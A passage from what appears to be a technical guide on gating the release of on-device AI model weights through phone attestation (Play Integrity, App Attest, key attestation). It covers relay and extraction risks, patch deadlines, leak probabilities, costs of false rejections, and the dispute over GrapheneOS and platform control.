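Binding the model key to the attested device makes a relay attack harder. The server encrypts the model key with a public key that the attestation covers, so the requester cannot substitute another key afterwards. How much this helps depends on whether the attestation shows where the private key is stored.

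| What the server checks | Where the private key may be | What the broker has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| An approval that covers no public key | On any device | The approval |
| App Attest or Play Integrity, with a public key in the request | On any device, if someone controls the broker's operating system | An approval that names the other device's key |
| Android key attestation for the decryption key | In the broker's secure hardware | The unwrapped model key or the weights |

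With App Attest, a broker who controls iOS can supply a public key from another computer. The server then encrypts the model key for that computer, so the broker never has to handle the model key. With Android key attestation, the broker's own phone has to unwrap the model key before another computer can use it.

Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *I-HITL*, which examines how a server can be sure that a person, and not an AI agent on the person's computer, approved an action. They proved that this requires a trusted device that is outside the agent's control and can attest that it generated a particular key. Their prototype uses Android phones and iPhones as the trusted devices.

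The proof assumes that the trusted device is honest, but a rooted broker can unwrap the model key and send the 32 bytes to anyone. If every customer downloads the same encrypted file, anyone who receives the key can decrypt it. Binding therefore stops people who can obtain an approval but cannot use the phone's private key or read the app's memory. It does not stop a broker with root, who could have copied the weights anyway.

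A thief with their own rooted phone doesn't need a broker. Relays are more useful to people who can't root a phone, or to the maker of an unlicensed app who wants a key for every new version of the model.

### Models that researchers have extracted since 2024

Researchers have repeatedly extracted models from real phones and apps. The table gives three confirmed cases.

| Models | Protection in place | Result |
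|---|---|---|
| Google's SafetyCore nudity filter, on a Pixel 6 (Guyomard and colleagues) | None | The team recovered the model and fooled it |
| Core ML models on Apple systems (Agyemang and colleagues) | No encryption that the team's scanner recognised | 368 of 1,137 items exposed their weights |
| Encrypted models in several real apps (Huang and colleagues) | Encryption, with the app decrypting the model on the phone | In a pilot study, an existing method failed on nearly half of the models and recovered the rest from memory |

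The SafetyCore model had one feature that might look like protection. Google had quantized it, which means storing the weights as small whole numbers to save space. Attackers usually need decimal weights to calculate which changes to an image will fool a model. But the file also contains the scale and offset for converting the numbers back. If *q* is a stored number, *s* the scale and *z* the offset, the original weight *w* is approximately:

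*w* ≈ *s*(*q* − *z*)

For example, a stored value of 53 becomes a weight of about 1.0 when the scale is 0.02 and the offset is 3. Guyomard and colleagues converted the whole model this way and saw no significant difference in its behaviour.

The Core ML items held about 370 MiB of readable weights. Agyemang and colleagues checked samples of the files for encryption keys and found none, and opening the files was enough to read the weights.

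The encrypted models are the most similar to the dictation app's. After recovering each model, Huang and colleagues loaded it and ran it on random data to check that it was complete. They did this to test a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer prove who owns a stolen model. A watermark can support a legal claim after a leak, but the thief still has a working copy.

Thieves can also automate model theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes DeMistify, a tool that extracts models and generates the scripts needed to reuse them. It succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%) and could bypass restrictions such as licence checks. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, the tool both analyses the app's code and observes the app as it runs.

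However, the same review cites a large study in which methods that read models from memory or infer them from physical traces worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. Searching the app files recovered 49% of the models. The failures on real apps are reassuring for a developer worried about someone scanning thousands of apps, but a person who wants one particular model can work on a single app for weeks.

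Some developers compile a model into machine code, which slows a thief down because there is no standard model file to find. But the review describes REDLC, a tool that uses machine learning to convert compiled models back into ordinary ones. *NeuroDeX* (2025) presents another such tool.

These results show how easily thieves can extract weights from a phone that already has them. They do not measure how often thieves get past an attestation gate, because the researchers tested the model's protection, not the server's decision to release it.

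### Patch deadlines

A patch deadline can prevent a theft only if the thief depends on a flaw that the manufacturer has already fixed. Google Project Zero (2026), a team that looks for unknown security flaws, described a flaw that gave control of the Pixel 10's kernel. Writing a full exploit took less than a day. The team reported the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Google released a fix 71 days later, in February 2026. In the meantime, vulnerable phones would have met even the strictest deadline.

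After the fix, the length of the deadline determines how long unpatched phones can keep passing. Consider a Pixel 10 that stopped at the January 2026 update, and count in whole months:

- With a one-month deadline, it passes until the end of February 2026.
- With the dictation app's six-month deadline, it passes until the end of July 2026.
- With a one-year deadline, like the one for Play Integrity's strong label, it passes until the end of January 2027.

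GhostLock creates the same problem. The developer of the Galaxy tool said it worked on phones with the June 2026 update or earlier, and Siddiqui mentions users who got it to work with the July update. In December 2026, the dictation app's server would still accept a phone that its owner had deliberately left on the June update.

When an exploit becomes public, a developer can add a fixed minimum patch date to the rolling deadline. Once a fix for GhostLock is available for a phone model, the server can require that update or a later one, even if older updates still meet the rolling deadline. The server should apply the minimum to the patch date that covers the flaw, because a recent date for the main Android system does not show that the kernel or the manufacturer's code has been fixed.

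When Buchanan published his demonstration, even fully updated Pixels had the flaw, so the developer had no safe update to require. It could have stopped releasing new models to Pixels until Google fixed the flaw, and processed the owners' speech on a server in the meantime. Existing customers could have kept the version they already had, since withdrawing it would not have recovered any stolen copies.

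A short deadline for installing security updates also excludes honest users. A phone that falls one month behind can miss fixes for more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), although most of them probably do not give an attacker root access. But many Android users could not install the October fixes immediately (Arntz, 2026, *Google issues Android security updates*), and a one-month deadline would lock them out because of their manufacturer's delay.

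Updates are less effective against hardware attacks. Buchanan's original method still worked on Pixels in August 2026, and he considers most such attacks impossible to patch in practice. It also worked on a cheap Samsung phone, the A07, until an update turned on an extra kernel protection. So an update can sometimes prevent an attacker from using a hardware error to gain root access, even though the hardware is still vulnerable.

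### Device counts and rate limits

Apple's fraud metric and the certificate count in some Android attestations can reveal a broker who uses a compromised device to get approvals for many others, but not a thief who needs only one approval to steal the model.

Apple suggests combining its metric with the server's own record of each user's attestations. If one account in the dictation app attests from a new device every day, the developer has a reason to investigate.

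A rate limit on key releases raises a broker's costs. Suppose the server allows each account three key releases every 30 days, and a subscription costs $10 a month. A broker who wants a separate release for each of 300 modified copies needs 100 accounts, which cost $1,000 a month. But if all customers share one model key, the limit has almost no effect, because the broker can obtain the key once and send it to all 300 copies.

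Rate limits work better when the server supplies something new each time, such as an answer from a model that runs in the cloud. The dictation app's server releases a model that the user can keep, so a limit that allows even one request won't stop a compromised device from stealing it.

### Short key lifetimes

Shortening the renewal period from 30 days to one day would not stop the thief in the earlier example, who needs about three minutes, but it would require every honest customer to connect to the internet each day.

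Short lifetimes are more useful when combined with patch deadlines and a new model key for each version. Siddiqui notes that people who use the GhostLock tool have to skip later updates. A Galaxy S25 Ultra kept on the June update will therefore fail the dictation app's six-month rule in January 2027. Its owner keeps any weights they have already copied, but the server won't send the phone the key to the next version.

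A thief could still find another exploit. GhostLock, Maar's work and the OnePlus flaws all became public within about two months, so in 2026 a thief might not have had to wait long. If the developer releases a better model every three months, the thief has to repeat the attack four times a year to keep up. That may deter someone who wants to sell an up-to-date copy, but not someone who is satisfied with the current one.

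### Checks while the app is running

An app can check for signs of root or tampering before it decrypts the model, and stop if it finds any. These checks can catch a phone that gained root after start-up, which attestation misses. Siddiqui reports that the GhostLock tool left Play Integrity intact, but that some security-focused apps might detect other root-related apps the owner installs later. A thief who needs root for only a few minutes does not have to install those apps, and so may avoid detection.

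As with SafetyNet's software checks, someone who controls the operating system can also hide the traces of root from the app.

In his demonstration, Buchanan posed as the camera app and sent requests to the phone's key storage from his own program, so any checks inside the camera app would not have run. A model thief could obtain and unwrap the model key in the same way, then decrypt the downloaded file without starting the dictation app.

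Runtime checks are most useful against people who use ready-made tools on the genuine app. A developer can change the checks with each release, so a method that worked on one version may fail on the next. If the phone's owner controls the kernel, the weights need to be somewhere the kernel cannot read, such as a protected virtual machine. Apps from Google Play cannot yet use protected virtual machines.

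## Deciding how strict the gate should be

A stricter gate makes copying the model less likely, but it also blocks more honest customers. The developer can estimate the size of both effects before choosing the rules.

### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose the dictation app has 5 million users with one phone each. Let *N* be the number of phones and *q* the chance that the owner of any one phone extracts the weights and publishes them. The chance that a given owner does not leak the model is 1 − *q*. If owners act independently, the chance that none of them does is 1 − *q* multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

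*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

For 5 million phones, the formula gives these results:

| Extraction chance per phone (*q*) | Average number of leaks (*Nq*) | Chance of at least one leak (*P*) |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 5 | 99% |
| One in 10 million | 0.5 | 39% |
| One in 100 million | 0.05 | 5% |

The values of *q* are illustrative, because the studies of extracted models did not measure how often thieves get past a gate. With these values, a gate that stops nine out of ten thieves who would otherwise succeed still leaves a chance of about two in five that the model leaks. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a *q* of about one in 500 million.

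Having fewer users also lowers the chance of a leak. With 50,000 phones and *q* at one in a million, that chance is 5%. But a thief who wants the model can sign up like anyone else, so *q* would probably rise as *N* fell.

The formula assumes that one owner's success does not affect another's. A public rooting tool breaks that assumption because it raises *q* for everyone whose phone it works on. Suppose *q* is one in 100 million without a public tool and rises to one in a million if a tool appears, and there is an even chance that one appears while the model is worth stealing. The chance of a leak is then 5% without the tool and 99% with it, or 52% overall.

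Making the everyday checks ten times as effective would lower this only to 50% if they had no effect on the tool. If the developer instead reacts fast enough to cut *q* tenfold once a tool is out, the chance falls to 22%. The developer would need to be ready, within hours, to set a new minimum patch date or stop releasing keys to the affected phone models.

### What false rejections cost

If a new rule wrongly rejects 1% of 5 million users, 50,000 people lose access to the model. If the same rule lowers *q* from one in a million to one in 10 million, it prevents 4.5 leaks on average, so the developer turns away about 11,000 honest customers for each leak prevented.

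The first leak does most of the damage, since later ones publish the same file. It is therefore more useful to look at the change in *P*. Let *P₁* and *P₂* be the chance of a leak before and after the new rule, *L* the cost of a leak, *F* the number of honest users refused and *v* the cost of refusing one of them. The rule pays for itself if:

(*P₁* − *P₂*) × *L* > *F* × *v*

If every refused customer leaves, and each would have brought in $60 of profit over the year, the rule loses the developer $3 million. In this example it also lowers the chance of a leak by 60 percentage points, so it pays only if a leak would cost more than $5 million. Sun and colleagues estimated that a thief could save about $770,000 in development costs, but a leak might cost the developer more than that in lost sales.

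Suppose instead that the developer keeps those customers by processing their speech on a server. Someone who dictates for ten minutes a day dictates about 61 hours a year. At an invented price of 10 cents an hour, serving that person costs about $6 a year, and the rule pays for itself if a leak would cost more than about $500,000. A good alternative for people who fail the check can therefore justify a stricter gate.

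The share of users who fail depends heavily on the rule. Google estimated how much its May 2025 changes would reduce each kind of Play Integrity response. The table applies those estimates to 5 million phones that had all passed before.

| What the gate requires | Estimated drop in passes | Phones newly refused |
|---|---|---|
| The device label | 0.4% | 20,000 |
| An account verdict showing that the app came from Google Play | 2.5% | 125,000 |
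| Optional signals, such as recent device activity | 7% | 350,000 |
| The strong label | 14.5% | 725,000 |

Most phones that lost the strong label probably did so only because they had gone a year without a security update, which is common on cheap and older phones. Some of the phones that lost it may belong to people the developer wants to keep out.

### Which honest users fail

**People with old phones.** The EU Age Verification Solution's *Threat Model* considers the same choice for an app that lets people prove they are over 18. Its designers accepted the risk that someone might copy proofs from an older phone without secure hardware, because they judged that excluding those phones would be worse. They could accept this risk since a proof reveals only that its holder is over 18 and should expire within three months.

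Stolen weights have no expiry date, so leniency towards old phones is easier to defend for a cheap model than for a valuable one.

Play Integrity cannot work on phones without Google services. Key attestation can, if the phone has an attestation key whose certificate chain ends at Google's root.

People who use GrapheneOS, an alternative operating system, can pass key attestation if the developer approves the system's boot keys. GrapheneOS publishes a signed list of these keys for 21 Pixel models, covering only devices that still get proper security updates. The developer has to check the list's signature and timestamp so that nobody can substitute an older list, and has to fetch it regularly because new phones have new keys.

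Approving these keys does not let in modified copies of GrapheneOS, which have a different boot key. But a gate that normally requires both key attestation and Play Integrity has to accept key attestation alone from GrapheneOS phones. Someone with a leaked keybox could then forge a record that identifies a phone as running GrapheneOS. The developer can prevent this by making the exception only when the certificate chain leads to Google's new root.

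Few other systems can use such an exception. The *About* page for Auditor, a phone-verification app from the GrapheneOS developers, says that most alternative systems lack full verified boot and that most phones do not support it with a custom key.

The May 2025 change could affect phones that employers enrol by QR code, NFC or Google's zero-touch method, according to Android Enterprise Community. A developer who sells the dictation app to businesses should test phones enrolled in each of these ways.

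App Attest sometimes fails on ordinary iPhones without an obvious reason. *DCAppAttestService errors*, a post by alemazz pa on Apple's developer forum, describes a live app where App Attest works for most users but fails unpredictably for a few, on real devices with the right settings. The developer could not reproduce the errors. Rate limits can also cause failures. In *Questions About App Attestation Rate Limiting and AppID-Level Quotas*, an Apple engineer explains that there is no single number of requests at which errors begin.

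### Outages and quotas

An outage can make every honest user fail at once. Google's status dashboard lists four Play Integrity incidents in 2025, none much longer than two hours, and three in 2026. Two of the 2026 incidents lasted about four and ten hours. The third lasted 15 days, from 23 June to 8 July, but it was probably not a general outage, because the only specific problem Google (2026) named was a delay for apps turning on the service for the first time. That delay would still have held up a developer who was about to launch a gate.

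If all 5 million users have Android phones and renew their keys every 30 days, the server handles about 167,000 renewals a day, nearly 17 times Play Integrity's default quota. A ten-hour outage would interrupt about 69,000 of them. The app can avoid most of this disruption by starting to renew five days before the key expires, which gives existing users time to retry.

That margin would not have been enough in October 2024, when an Android security incident made some phones fail Play Integrity's checks for 20 days. In such a case, the developer can extend the renewal date for phones that already have the model and still withhold the key from new users.

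### The dispute over who controls the phone

Some critics object to attestation even when it works perfectly. In July 2026 the EFF, an American digital rights group, criticised Google's reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification experiment, which uses a phone's attestation to decide whether a visitor may use a website or app. In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, Doctorow (2026) argues that a device should act for its owner. With attestation, secure hardware that the owner cannot override reports on the phone, and a company can refuse service until the owner changes the software. He compares the experiment to Web Environment Integrity, a 2023 proposal for browsers that Google dropped after a public outcry.

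Much of Doctorow's argument concerns websites that might refuse people who block adverts or trackers. A model gate has a narrower purpose, and developers understandably don't want to give away their weights. But the gate still makes the phone report facts that its owner cannot withhold, and it penalises people who choose a different operating system even if they never try to copy anything.

GrapheneOS objects mainly to who decides which systems count as trustworthy. The project argues that its system is more secure than the ones Play Integrity accepts, and that Play Integrity excludes it because GrapheneOS does not license Google's apps. Rudra (2026), in *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*, reports that the project calls Play Integrity illegal and accuses Google of threatening phone makers over their app licences if they work with GrapheneOS.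 The project does not try to fake certification because it considers doing so fragile.

GrapheneOS also objects to replacing Google with another central authority. In March 2026 it called on developers to boycott Unified Attestation, a European alternative to Play Integrity that it considered no better, according to PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026).

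Google replies that Play Integrity does not block anyone, because developers choose whether to use it and how to act on its verdicts. It also says that it cannot vouch for the security, privacy or compatibility of an uncertified system. The first point is correct, but Google decides which systems get the device label, so a developer who requires it also adopts Google's list of acceptable systems. The developer is responsible for that choice and can use key attestation to make exceptions.

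Companies that use the checks give practical reasons for them. In 2026 GrapheneOS users reported that Volkswagen's app no longer let them control their cars. According to Consumer Rights Wiki, the company's support staff answered that the app relied on "security-relevant system components and certified Android standards". They did not explain in that answer why key attestation would not be enough.

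Mozilla has taken a milder approach with Firefox for Android. It added Play Integrity to limit use of AI features that run on servers, according to *Firefox for Android adding Google Integrity checks* (Sneddon, 2026). Someone whose phone fails the check may lose those features but can still use the browser. Mozilla also said it was open to less restrictive kinds of attestation.

### What regulators and courts have done

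European institutions acted against Google over Android in 2026, but not over attestation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine* that the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the company's final appeal against the antitrust fine of €4.1 billion on 2 July. That case concerned Google's terms for phone makers and networks.

Two weeks later, the EU used the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest technology platforms can treat their rivals, to order Google to open Android to rival AI assistants and share search data with competitors (Stan, 2026, *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*). In August, two Google security executives replied that giving outside AI agents deep access to Android would undermine its security (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026, *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of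 AI*).

A GrapheneOS user also complained to the European Commission about Play Integrity and posted the reply in a forum thread, *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*. The Commission's team promised to take the information into account but announced no investigation. GrapheneOS wants to speak to the US Department of Justice, though Rudra reported no legal action as of 20 November 2026.

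The EU has faced the same dispute over its own age-verification app. According to the app's documentation in 2025, future versions would use Play Integrity and App Attest. After complaints, the app's developer Scytales said the checks would not depend on Google or Apple, according to Biometric Update's *EU age verification app integrity checks won't depend on Google, Apple*. heise online's *Too much Google* reports that the developers also removed the reference to Play Integrity from the documentation.

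However, the project kept attestation. Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* quotes a maintainer who said hardware-bound attestation was a requirement the project could not simply drop. Organisations that deploy the app can still decide whether to add Play Integrity, App Attest or root detection.

None of these decisions settles whether a model gate may require Play Integrity. A gate that accepts approved alternative systems through key attestation would be easier to adapt if regulators later objected to Google's control over certification.

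### What to do when a phone fails

When a check fails, the server should first help honest users fix the problem. For Play Integrity, Google offers prompts that an app can show to guide users through fixing a network error, updating Google Play services or replacing an unofficial copy of the app. One version also helps users regain the strong label. The app should then request a new verdict.

If the phone still fails, the developer has four main options.

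| Response | What the user gets | Risk to the valuable weights | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No dictation | None | Honest users lose the feature |
| Offer a smaller model | Less accurate dictation that works offline | None, because the phone never receives them | The developer has to maintain a second model |
| Run the request on a server | The best accuracy, with a connection | Someone may use the answers to train an imitation | Speech leaves the phone, and each request costs money |
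| Allow access with monitoring | The full model | The same as without a gate | The developer cannot see the owner copy the weights |

Google recommends a range of responses, such as allowing access with limits, because attackers find a simple yes or no easier to imitate. This works well for actions that the server controls each time, but not for a model key, because any user who gets the key can decrypt the whole file. The server can instead limit the alternatives to the key, for example by capping how many minutes of speech a phone that fails attestation can send each day.

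A smaller model should be one whose theft the developer could accept. If the developer trains it to imitate the valuable model, a thief will gain some of the valuable model's ability, though less than by stealing the valuable model itself.

Server processing is usually the best alternative for dictation, but the app should ask permission before uploading speech from someone who chose offline dictation for privacy. A user who refuses can have the smaller model.

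Monitoring cannot protect the weights because someone can steal them without any network traffic. It is useful when the developer does not mind losing the model but wants to learn how many of the phones that fail attestation are genuine.

### Measuring before enforcing

Google advises developers to start by collecting verdicts without acting on them, so they can estimate how many users a rule would reject. But if the server releases the key for a valuable model to everyone during this trial, a thief can copy the model before enforcement begins. The dictation app should run the trial before the model is available, or with a smaller model.

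The trial can be small. If 10,000 randomly chosen users take part and 100 fail, the true failure rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. Play Integrity's default quota allows that many requests in one day. The developer should also look at the results by phone model, age and country, because a 1% average could hide a phone model that fails half the time.

A failed attestation check does not show whether a user is honest. The developer can contact a few dozen people who failed and check for common causes, such as a company's phone settings or a missing update. After launch, the server can apply a stricter rule to 5% of new requests and compare complaints and cancellations before applying it to everyone.

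### Rules for three kinds of model

The table gives a starting point for an independent developer. A low-value model might be one that detects a single spoken word, and a valuable one might be the dictation model. A highly sensitive model is one whose leak the developer could not accept.

| Decision | Low-value model | Valuable model | Highly sensitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does it run? | On the phone | On phones that pass | On the developer's server |
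| Android check | Play Integrity, recorded but not enforced | Key attestation and Play Integrity's strong label on Android 13 and later | No phone check justifies releasing the weights |
| Apple check | App Attest, recorded but not enforced | App Attest with the App Store launch category, and a new attestation for each model version | No phone check justifies releasing the weights |
| Oldest security update | No limit | Six months, or a later minimum date after a public exploit | Does not affect access to the weights |
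| GrapheneOS | Accept | Accept its published boot keys with a chain to the new root | Same server access as other users |
| Response to a failed check | Release the model and monitor | Offer server processing or a smaller model | Limit or refuse server requests |
| Outage of the checking service | Release the model | Withhold from new users and extend existing renewal dates | Rely on accounts and rate limits |

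For the low-value model, even recording the checks may not be worth the effort. The developer could publish the weights or include them in the app unencrypted, which avoids false rejections.

The rules for the valuable model reject many people, so they make sense only if those people have an acceptable alternative. Requiring the strong label and the App Store launch category turns away Android phones with old updates and iPhones without iOS 27. If the trial shows that 20% of customers would fail, the developer could accept the device label or older versions of iOS, which would raise the chance of a leak. Phones with factory attestation keys can start with server processing.

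A developer can also move a model between columns as it ages. When a better dictation model comes out, the old one loses value, and the developer can offer it to phones that fail the stricter check instead of training a separate, smaller model for them.

### When to keep the weights off phones

The simplest case for keeping the weights on a server is when doing so costs less than the expected loss from a leak. At $6 per user, serving all 5 million users would cost about $30 million a year. If the gate leaves a 39% chance of a leak during that year, a leak would have to cost more than about $76 million for the server to be cheaper. By this measure, shipping the weights is the better choice for most dictation models.

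The calculation fails when money cannot repair the damage. A developer should not ship weights that could help people cause serious physical harm or that may reveal private records from the training data. Nor should it ship a fraud detector that stops working once criminals can test their methods against a private copy. It also should not ship weights that a contract or law forbids it to disclose, because an attestation gate cannot guarantee that they will stay secret.

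Some products can split the work between the phone and a server. For example, the phone could run a model that turns speech into rough text, and the server could run the sensitive model that corrects it. The text would still leave the phone and the corrections would need a connection, but the developer would not have to rely on the phone to keep the sensitive weights secret.
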